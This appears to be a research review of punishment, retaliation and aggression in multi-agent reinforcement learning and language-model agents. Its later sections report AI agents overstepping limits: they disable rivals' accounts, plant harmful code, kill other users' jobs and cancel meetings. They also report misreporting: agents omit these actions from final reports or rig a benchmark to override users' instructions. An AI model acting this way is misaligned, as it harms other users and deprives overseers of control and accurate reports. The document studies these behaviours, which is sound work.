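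Köster and colleagues then added a pointless rule against eating a harmless berry. For part of the middle of training, groups with both rules earned more than groups with only the useful one. The additional offences gave agents more practice at punishing, and more punishment taught everyone to avoid the poison sooner. In a test that put individual agents in an empty room with a single marked player, those trained with the pointless rule were quicker to attack that player.

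The agents enforced both rules in the same way, because a mark brought the same reward whatever had caused it. They would presumably have enforced a harmful rule just as readily. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out another limit of the experiment: berries were plentiful, so an agent's interests didn't conflict with the group's. Punishment taught agents to stop harming themselves, which is easier than teaching them to give up something that benefits them.

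### Matching the penalty to the offence

Tang and colleagues criticise methods that pay agents to punish, and their own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, offers no such payment. It takes most of the decision out of the agent's hands. Each agent follows three steps:

1. It trains a neural network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it more probability than an even spread over all possible actions would.
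2. It sets the size of the penalty in proportion to that probability, with the full penalty for the most harmful action.
3. It starts by punishing every defection. For each later period in which the other agent's defections remain common and fail to fall, it lowers the probability that it will punish.

A separate network chooses the agent's ordinary actions and learns to avoid penalties. The agent also learns what to punish, but a fixed formula determines whether it accepts a loss in order to punish.

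In a public goods game with five players, each could contribute 1 point, which the fund tripled and shared equally. A contributor got back 0.6 points from its own contribution, a net loss of 0.4. If each of the four others takes more than 0.1 points from a player that doesn't contribute, contributing becomes the better choice. In simulations, everyone cooperated when the full penalty was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost up to 1.4 points by punishing. At a penalty of 0.2, everyone cooperated only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4.

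Players also received larger penalties for contributing less. In a version of the game with two levels of partial contribution, players that gave nothing received the full penalty, those that gave the smaller partial amount received 79% of it, those that gave the larger partial amount received 70%, and those that contributed fully received none.

Methods that reward agents for punishing did badly in the same tests. In the game of red and blue coins described earlier, one such method led both agents to punish every action and never learn to collect coins. Agents that could punish but got no bonus for it didn't learn to punish effectively either.

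Recognising defections mattered far more to these results than adjusting how often to punish. In the coin game, agents using the full method scored 24.63 together. They scored 24.62 when they punished every defection regardless of its effect, and 0.01 when the network that identified defections was random. The adjustment made little difference because the agents were playing copies of themselves, which soon stopped defecting. Against programmed opponents that always defected, the full method gradually stopped punishing, while the version without the adjustment kept punishing.

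These scores leave out what the agents lost by punishing and by receiving penalties, so they measure cooperation but not whether its benefits outweighed those losses. The network also identifies defection by what lowers the agent's own reward, so an agent that treats every such loss as an offence might punish a co-player that is competing fairly.

### When punishment reduces total harm

Every punishment makes the group poorer at first. The table shows its immediate effect on the punisher, the target and the two together, including any bonus.

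| | Punisher | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods example | −3 | −9 | −12 |
| Wolff | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing a defector | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Köster and colleagues, hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Köster and colleagues, hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Punishment reduces total harm only if later cooperation makes up for the loss it causes. In the public goods example, a free rider that keeps its 20 points costs the group 12 points a round. Two punishers add a loss of 24 points, so they need to bring about two additional rounds of full contribution to offset it. If the free rider never changes, punishing it in every round triples the group's loss, from 12 points to 36 a round. A method that stops punishing when punishment has no effect, like that of Tang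 and colleagues, limits this loss.

Even when punishment brings cooperation, punishing cooperators by mistake can cancel out the gains. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, punishing one cooperator reduced rewards as much as punishing 13 defectors. Populations that used both direct and third-party punishment cooperated the most and the soonest, but earned the least. They had two opportunities to punish after every interaction and never fully stopped punishing cooperators. Populations with only direct punishment cooperated slightly less but earned the most, because they learned to punish only defectors and then rarely had to. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly under third-party punishment that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish.

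Counter-punishment makes it even harder for the group to break even. If the free rider in the public goods example strikes back at both punishers on the same terms, the group loses another 24 points and needs four more rounds of full contribution instead of two. A longer relationship gives the group more time to recover the loss, but in Wolff's model it also gives the free rider more reason to strike back.

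The experiments with learning agents barely test the danger of revenge. Defectors in Zhao and colleagues' simulation could not punish anyone. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decided whether to punish based only on moves in the prisoner's dilemma, so they could not respond to being punished. In Köster and colleagues' world, an agent that hit back lost 20 points unless its attacker had also broken a rule. Punishment worked in these experiments, but under conditions that largely ruled out revenge. In Nikiforakis's experiment, people who could take revenge ended up worse off than if nobody had been able to punish.

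## Attack and exclusion in simulated worlds with scarce resources

In most of the games discussed so far, an attack or a punishment is a single move. In a grid world, an agent has to find a rival, turn to face it and fire, which takes time it could have spent gathering food. Researchers use these worlds to test whether agents that earn points only for food will learn to attack one another.

These agents usually learn by deep reinforcement learning. Each agent sees the squares around it as a picture, and a neural network estimates the value of each action from that picture. There are far too many possible pictures to list the estimates in a table.

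### When removing a rival pays

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points directly from a hit.

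Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit kept a rival out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when either delay was longer, counting only the time when both agents were in play.

Suppose a map produces one apple, worth one point, every 10 steps, and two agents share the apples equally. An agent that spends 10 steps hunting its rival gives up 0.5 points. If it removes the rival for 25 steps, it gains the rival's share, which is 1.25 points. If the rival returns after 5 steps, the gain is only 0.25 points and the attack isn't worthwhile. An attack also gains nothing if apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them.

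Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, because an attacker gives up apples now to get more later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker in the example gives up 0.48 points for the 25-step removal and gains 1.00. With a factor of 0.9, it gives up 0.33 and gains only 0.16. Where apples were very plentiful, even the more patient agents did not learn to attack.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In their second game, where two wolves earned more by catching prey together, larger networks increased cooperation because cooperating was the harder skill. In Gathering, a larger store of past experience reduced attacks, apparently because it helped agents more with dodging than with aiming.

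To find out what kind of game the agents were playing, Leibo and colleagues reduced Gathering to a table with two choices:

1. They took peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals.
2. They paired policies of each kind for an episode, recorded the rewards, and repeated this with other policies until the averages settled.
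3. They checked whether the averages formed a social dilemma.

Let R be each agent's reward when both are peaceful and P each agent's reward when both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets T and the peaceful agent gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and there is at least one of two motives for attacking, which Leibo and colleagues call greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both motives, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any.

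The value of S depends on the choice of peaceful policies. These policies came from worlds with little fighting, where agents had little practice at dodging. An agent that had learned to dodge without firing back might have done better against an attacker.

An agent does better by firing at a rival whether the rival is attacking it (fear) or peaceful (greed), so firing at an attacker need not be retaliation. An agent that fires at both has a degree of reciprocity of zero. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired, not who fired first, so their results are evidence of competition for apples rather than retaliation. Some shots may also have been pre-emptive, since removing a rival stops it from firing.

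### Territory in a shared harvest

In Gathering, apples always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a larger game, now usually called Harvest, in which agents can destroy the supply. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain nearby:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
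|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

An agent that leaves five apples in a patch waits an average of 10 steps for each missing one to return. If it leaves one, it waits 100 steps, and if it takes them all, the patch stays bare until the next episode. A single hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, firing brings no reward, and its only drawback is the time it takes.

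An agent on its own learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases. At first, the agents wandered almost at random, found plenty of apples and soon stopped firing because it gained them nothing. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at collecting apples that they exhausted the supply well before each episode ended. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

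After about 1,500 episodes, agents discovered that they could remove a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. At first they did this only when apples were very scarce, but they gradually began to do it when apples were more plentiful too. As the attacks increased, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were gathering at any one time. An agent removed 20 times misses half of a 1,000-step episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove rivals, harvesting was much less sustainable.

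The attacks protected the apples by limiting the damage that rivals could do, even if no agent was deterred or learned restraint. But the agents attacked more than was good for the group. Average rewards were highest with seven peaceful agents in the group. Late in training, though, an agent earned more with an aggressive policy than with a peaceful one, no matter how many of the others were peaceful, so all would attack if they followed that incentive.

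Perolat and colleagues then let only one of twelve agents fire. This agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than the other eleven, which generally exhausted the apples elsewhere. It was keeping rivals away from food, not retaliating for attacks or preventing them, since no other agent could fire. If eating the apples counts as harm, removing an intruder before it ate any would count as pre-emption, but the experiment measured only where agents went and how much they collected.

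When every agent could fire, territory made the group less equal. On maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead faded when all areas were equally productive but lasted when apples grew more densely in one area. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

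### How to tell retaliation from pre-emption

The agents in both studies could hardly have retaliated, because they chose each action from the current picture and had no memory of earlier pictures. In Harvest, all rivals appeared in the same colour. An agent returning after 25 steps had no record of which rival had removed it, so it could respond only to an attack still in view.

A test for retaliation needs agents that can remember an attack or see a mark on the attacker. The experimenter stops training the agent and places it in many scenes with a programmed rival, which always takes the same path towards the same apples and so poses the same threat to them. In half the scenes, the rival has attacked the agent earlier. In the other half, the agent has missed an equal number of steps for some other reason, so its hunger and position don't differ between the halves.

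A past attack may also warn of another one, so the test should include rivals that can no longer fire. These need a visible sign whose meaning the agent has learned in training. Suppose the agent fires in the following shares of scenes:

| | Rival cannot fire | Rival can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has not attacked | 10% | 30% |
| Rival attacked earlier | 25% | 50% |

The agent fires at a harmless rival in 10% of scenes because it competes with the rival for apples. The rate rises to 30% when the rival might attack, and this increase is pre-emption because nothing else differs. The rate rises from 10% to 25% when the rival attacked earlier, and this increase is retaliation because the earlier attack no longer indicates danger. If the danger and the earlier attack had separate effects, the agent would fire at an armed rival that had attacked earlier in 45% of scenes. The actual rate is 50%,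 and the extra 5 points suggest that the agent also treats an attack as a warning.

A reviewer of Perolat and colleagues' paper suggested something similar. In the reviews published by the NIPS conference (2017), the reviewer asked how agents would behave if they could tell which of the others in view used the beam, and whether they would form alliances or avoid each other.

### Agents that know whom they are facing

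Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, gave ten agents in Harvest a visible sign of how the others had behaved. The agents rated one another by fixed rules. An agent's reputation fell when others saw it take one of the last two apples in view, stand where no apples were left, or fire at an agent in good standing. Each agent saw those it rated badly in red and the rest in yellow. Each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to its reward at every step.

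Groups without reputations ended up collecting about 50 apples per agent, while those with reputations collected more than 110. Agents also attacked those with bad reputations more often, particularly when everyone shared opinions with everyone else. But this wide sharing made rewards less equal. Wu suggests that agents with a bad reputation may have been removed repeatedly, with little chance to repair it.

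These agents responded to past behaviour, but the rules encouraged them to. Firing at another agent damaged the attacker's reputation only if the target was in good standing. A reputation of 0.5 brought as much reward in two steps as an apple, so agents had a strong reason to choose targets in bad standing. The colour red also did not show whether a rival had attacked someone or eaten too many apples. A shot at a red agent could therefore be retaliation, punishment on behalf of others, or an attempt to get more apples without losing reputation.

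Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built reciprocity into the reward itself. They trained one selfish agent, the innovator, alongside one or more imitators. An imitator earned the usual points but lost some according to

(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

Niceness measures how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed the other agent. In one version, the experimenters defined it by hand. In another, the imitator learned to estimate how each of the innovator's actions changed its own expected reward.

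In the game of red and blue coins, for example, taking a coin of the other agent's colour counts as −1. If the innovator has just taken three such coins and the imitator none, the squared difference is 9. If the imitator takes one in return, this falls to 4. The imitator therefore has a reason to harm the innovator even when it gains nothing else, and to stop when the innovator stops.

The innovator learned to behave better because the imitators soon matched its behaviour. In a five-agent game like the river-cleaning one described earlier, it periodically went to clean and several imitators joined in. In Harvest, groups with imitators exhausted the apples at first, then recovered and harvested more sustainably than selfish groups. Imitators that copied only the innovator's typical actions did not help, because they did not respond to what it had just done. When Eccles and colleagues continued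 training copies of the innovator without imitators in the river game, the copies soon cleaned less.

This is retaliation, and the imitators had to learn how to do it in a complicated world. But the designers had supplied the motive, much as natural selection supplied a reward for punishing in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation. The response was also less effective when it was less clear. In the coin game, the imitators fell short of the near-perfect cooperation achieved by an earlier method that switched between a fully cooperative policy and a fully selfish one.

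Agents can also learn to treat individuals differently without any such reward. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, paired six agents at random to play one round of Chicken at a time. Each agent saw only the identity of its opponent and chose to play hawk or dove:

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
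| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

In each pair, one agent learned to play hawk and the other dove. The payoffs help explain how. If the opponent plays hawk with probability h, playing hawk gives an average payoff of 5 − 15h and playing dove gives −2h, so hawk is better when h is below 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent plays hawk slightly more often than this and the other slightly less, the first learns to play hawk even more and the second learns to play dove.

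These small initial differences arose by chance, and so did the resulting order. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, which formed 248 different hierarchies. All but 17 of those hierarchies were simple rankings from top to bottom. The relationships weakened when the experimenters sometimes replaced the opponent's identity with a random one.

Rachum and colleagues describe the dominant agent's behaviour as punishment, because a subordinate that plays hawk loses 10 points instead of 2. But the dominant agent chooses at the same time as its opponent and has no information about the opponent's earlier moves. It plays hawk against that opponent whether or not the opponent has challenged it, which deters challenges without retaliation. The damage still depends on what the subordinate does, because a fight requires two hawks.

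The order could outlast most of the agents that had created it. When four untrained agents joined two experienced ones, the relationships that formed among the four newcomers typically matched 80% of those in the original population, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Perhaps a newcomer that had to yield to the experienced agents also became more ready to yield to others.

### The effect of rewards, costs and training partners

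Changing the reward can change who attacks whom. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. With two agents, the reward becomes

own reward − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead),

where the last two amounts compare the agents' recent rewards. The β term makes it less attractive to take apples from a poorer rival, but the α term can make it attractive to attack a richer one. Suppose α is 0.5, an agent has recently earned 2 points and its rival 6. The agent loses 2 points for being behind. If it removes the rival until the rival's recent earnings have fallen to 4, it loses only 1, even if it has collected no extra apples.

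Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Fairness over Equality*. When agents differ in what they can earn, one that earns less may defect to close the gap even though the others are cooperating. The paper's remedy is to compare each agent's recent reward with the range of rewards it has received so far before comparing it with other agents' rewards.

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) replaced the points for apples in Harvest with rewards from a learned model. They ranked whole episodes by a social goal such as peace, equality or sustainability, and trained the model to predict which actions led to better episodes. Changing only the goal produced groups that behaved differently in the same world, including agents that held back when apples were scarce. Scarcity therefore does not always produce the aggression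 that Perolat and colleagues observed, which was a response to rewards for apples alone.

Whether agents learn to attack also depends on the penalty for using the beam and on its effect on the target. In the Gathering example, removing a rival for 25 steps brought a net gain of 0.75 points before discounting, so a penalty of 1 point per attack would have made attacking unprofitable. Köster and colleagues' agents lost 20 points for hitting an unmarked player, and they learned to stop. Eccles and colleagues used a version of Harvest in which the beam imposed a fine. A fined rival can keep eating, so the fine benefits the attacker only if the rival changes its behaviour. Removal benefits the attacker even if the rival learns nothing, so agents learn to use it more easily, but it is a poor test of deterrence.

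Most of these agents also met only partners that had learned alongside them. This training has a weakness similar to that of self-play, because the agents practise only against the behaviour that their own group develops. It isn't strictly self-play, since each agent had its own network or its own experience. In Rachum and colleagues' experiment, two agents that had each reached the top of their own population would probably both play hawk if they met, and lose 10 points each. New partners can also make an agent less restrained. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSocialJax* that when five different language models shared an orchard, the model that had best preserved the apples among its own copies stopped leaving them to regrow.

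## How language-model agents respond to rivals that get in their way

Agents in the grid worlds needed hundreds of episodes to learn that attacking a rival could benefit them. An agent built from a language model can turn against a rival after one bad encounter, without any change to the model itself.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it receives before it acts. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent acts, but the context grows. In a repeated game, for example, a program gives the model the rules and the moves so far, and prompts it for its next move. The program then adds the result to the text and prompts the model again, so a rival's defection can change the model's next move.

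A Q-learner, which learns from reward, may have to lose many points before its estimates change enough for it to act differently. A score in a language model's prompt does not change the model's weights, and it affects the model's choice only if earlier training has made the model inclined to pursue points. That training includes huge amounts of human writing, with many examples of how people respond to betrayal, so the model does not need to discover retaliation by trial and error. It may also retaliate when this gains it nothing, because no loss of reward adjusts its weights during the task. If the program deletes the record of what a rival did, the agent treats that rival like one it has never met.

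### Forgiving a defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would forgive a co-player that defected only once. In each round of their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and its victim gets nothing. Against an opponent programmed to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others.

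GPT-4 cooperated throughout with an unconditional cooperator and with another copy of itself, so the single defection by this opponent did change its behaviour. But refusing to forgive also raised GPT-4's score to 90 points, from the 72 it would have got by always cooperating, and cut its opponent's score from 82 to 10. Defecting could not deter this opponent, which was going to cooperate anyway.

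GPT-4's response to a defection depended on how the prompt explained it. When the experimenters told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. GPT-4 is an old model that already appeared in the paper's first version, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, among both people and language models.

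Models from different companies can respond very differently to the same defection. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments between language models and programmed strategies, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the game would end after each round, up to 20 past moves and the goal of scoring as many points as possible. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other player got none. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase of the tournament.

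In one tournament, models from three companies played against one another, against an agent that moved at random, and against a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The first two columns of the table show how often each model cooperated after a defection. The last two show what an opponent that always defects and one that always cooperates would earn per round in a long game against each model, if the model responded only to the previous round and kept to its measured rates.

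| | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after mutual defection | Constant defector earns | Constant cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Constant defection would score slightly higher than cooperation against Claude 3 Haiku, so a persistent exploiter would have no reason to stop. But the model met mostly cooperative opponents here, and it might have forgiven a persistent exploiter less often. Forgiving these opponents did it little harm. It went from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three and Gemini rose to six.

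Gemini adjusted most to the length of the game. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, but in only 2% when the chance was 75%. In the 75% tournament, it defected whatever its opponent had just done, so it was not retaliating. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in that tournament and had disappeared by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected which strategies survived.

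Newer models depart from these company styles. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, covering almost 827,000 decisions. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, starting from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A user who replaces a model with its successor may therefore get an agent that treats its partners quite differently.

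GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated even in the first round, before anyone could have provoked it, so it was not retaliating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last, when the co-player could no longer respond. This fits a policy that cooperates only while defection could bring retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%.

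Models can also sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), players could exchange messages and did not know that the game would end after 15 rounds. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The paper's first version wrongly described the game as having a known maximum length, for which theory predicts constant defection. The observed cooperation is compatible with theory when the length is unknown.

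### Three copies with incompatible tasks

A prisoner's dilemma leaves an agent little room to escalate, because the worst it can do is defect. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents could do much more. The experiment was inspired by behaviour the company had observed in real deployments. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same Python program into a different target language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 such episodes per model.

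Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though none had been malicious when the conflict began. The set-up helps explain this assumption. Suppose the first agent follows its instructions and installs its version in Rust. The second agent, also following its instructions, wants TypeScript and replaces the Rust version with its own. The first agent then finds its finished work gone, and when this happens again, sabotage seems a reasonable explanation.

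If the first agent blocks the second to protect its work, the second really has been attacked, and any countermeasure it takes will seem to confirm the first agent's mistaken suspicion. Anthropic's agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work, whereas the Wikipedia bots could only edit pages.

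Using copies of one model may have made the conflict worse. In other tests, Anthropic found that copies in similar situations tend to act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. If one copy takes a lost file as an attack, the other two are likely to do the same.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

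- **Force:** one agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their access rights.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when the four hours ran out.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a person to intervene. Agents running Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

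The 98% figure overstates how restrained Mythos 5 was, because it measures only how episodes ended. In some episodes, an agent first won by force and later reversed its actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before looking for a better solution, and concludes that restraint does not automatically improve as other abilities do.

An agent that can lock out a rival may still fail to reach a truce. A lockout takes technical skill, and a more skilled agent can do it sooner. A truce requires the agent to consider why the other is interfering, and to stop pursuing its own task when the instructions conflict. Developers want agents that overcome obstacles without help, but an agent that is good at this may overcome a colleague in the same way. Recognising that a rival may be harmless does not by itself stop an agent from using force. One copy of Mythos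 Preview considered revoking the others' access and called the step "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still weighed this against the prospect of an endless conflict.

A truce can also depart from what users asked for. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Its version won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

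This experiment does not distinguish retaliation from protecting work in progress, because an agent could lock another out for either reason. Anthropic could have compared these episodes with others in which a technical fault deleted the agent's work, or in which each agent knew from the start that a colleague had a conflicting order. GPT-4 was more forgiving when told about possible mistakes, which suggests that such information might prevent some conflicts.

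### Harm to a task that poses no threat

Agents will also push aside a program that has done nothing to them. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 conflicts over things such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. In each test, a harmless task was already using something the agent would need for its own job. The researchers then gave the agent that job and checked whether the first task survived.

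In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its job and the existing task failed. GPT-5.5, for example, had to start a training job but found the processor in use, so it shut down the other program and reported only that training was running. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to book the room for a client. Xie and colleagues call this "destructive resource preemption", but it more closely resembles the competition for apples in Gathering than a pre-emptive strike against a likely attacker.

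The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the rest, so failure to notice the other task does not explain most of the interference. Agents left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of the runs in which they reported the conflict. When they had deliberately displaced a task, 31.9% of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done.

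Claude Sonnet 5 displaced the existing task in 25.2% of its runs, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in up to 61.2%. The program that gives a model its instructions and tools also affected its decisions. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same case in two such programs, its decision whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons.

These results make the attacks in Anthropic's experiment harder to interpret. The agents may have been more aggressive because they mistakenly believed their rivals were hostile, but an agent may also shut down another's work simply because that work is in the way. Neither experiment measures how much each cause contributed.

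### Scarcity and survival

If agents attack rivals that hold something they need, they should attack more often when it is scarce. The evidence is mixed, and much depends on what the attacker gains.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid with limited energy. Moving used 2 units of energy a step and staying put used 1, and agents died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no other energy on the map.

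GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them. In some trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

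Few of these attacks can count as retaliation on the evidence given. Masumori and Ikegami quote one agent that cited an earlier attack by its neighbour, but they do not report how often attackers had been attacked first. The test mostly concerns competition for the last of the energy.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli let agents harm rivals for no direct gain. Five small models earned energy by answering questions and spent it on every word they generated. An agent that ran out stopped working unless another donated energy to it. In one version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but it had to give up its attempt to earn 200 to 800 units that day.

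Agents chose this sabotage only four times across all the runs. The same model chose it each time, and only when each agent was told to maximise its own energy. Hansen and colleagues found subtler self-interest in the advice agents gave one another. Agents with individual goals more often recommended the same question to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward.

Scarcity didn't cause a general collapse either. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions, the three smallest models with individual goals stayed active for all 30 rounds. But the researchers tested scarcity and sabotage in separate versions of the world, so their results don't show whether scarcity would have led to sabotage.

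A shared goal had a stronger effect. Agents told to maximise only their own energy never donated any in the basic version. When the goal was the group's total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to larger models that had run out of energy. That agent ran out in two of the five runs, which had never happened to it under individual goals. The larger models used up the donated energy faster than they could earn it back.

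The contrast between the two worlds resembles the results for agents that learned from reward. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, as in Gathering, removing a rival freed something the attacker could use. In the Energy Society, a saboteur only made others poorer and gave up a chance to earn. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the difference in what attackers gained may not be the only cause of the contrast.

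Agents that can talk to each other can also respond to scarcity by making deals. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had groups of five coding agents share one machine for running programs. Each agent had its own task, a deadline and a budget for bidding, and could send private messages before ranking who should go first. They tested eight models, examined more than 1,500 records of the models' behaviour, and used other language models to classify the agents' tactics.

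Newer and larger models traded favours, formed alliances and protected their reputations. Claude Opus 5 exchanged favours in 19% of negotiating rounds and GLM-5.3 in 18%, and some agents gave up a better place in the queue to honour an earlier promise. Most of the smaller models did none of this and relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

Agents sometimes formed exclusionary alliances, in which an agent favoured its partner over rivals with similar needs. These alliances appeared in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Claude Opus 5. Agents could exclude a rival without attacking it, and the operators had not authorised the alliances.

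These relationships depended on a record of past dealings. When Kumar and colleagues removed GLM-5.3's memory between rounds, exchanges of favours fell from 18% of rounds to zero, and alliances from 27% to zero. Even with memory, the arrangements often gave way to bidding wars later in a run. One reason may be that writing a report after each task encouraged agents to drop any approach that had failed.

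Agents that keep promises might not punish those that break them, and Kumar and colleagues leave testing this to later work. They also have not established whether the alliances helped or harmed the group as a whole.

### Role-play, suspected tests and forced conflicts

A language model may attack because the text it is given reads like a story in which a character would attack. Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct their agents to survive, but the prompt warned them that they could die, told them that they could kill others for energy and asked for their "thoughts and feelings". Every reply also had a space for naming a target. The agents behaved similarly when the wording was milder, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill".

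Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game had a larger effect. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, but it is equally consistent with role-play, since a model playing a role might also act differently when the scene is described differently. If each condition had six trials, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.08).

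Researchers have checked the repeated games more thoroughly. Akata and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options, the background story, the length of the game and the currency. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all versions except two that paid in coins. Affonso randomised the labels. To test whether models merely recite famous strategies, Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the expected length of the game and had the models play each other. Gemini changed its play sharply in the shortest games, which rules out a fixed habit of playing tit-for-tat, though it may also have learned from its training data that short games favour defection.

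*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) applies such checks to newer models, including GPT-5.2, by varying the model's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the game's history. Hansen and colleagues changed their wording only where an experiment required it, and they warn that other wording could change behaviour greatly.

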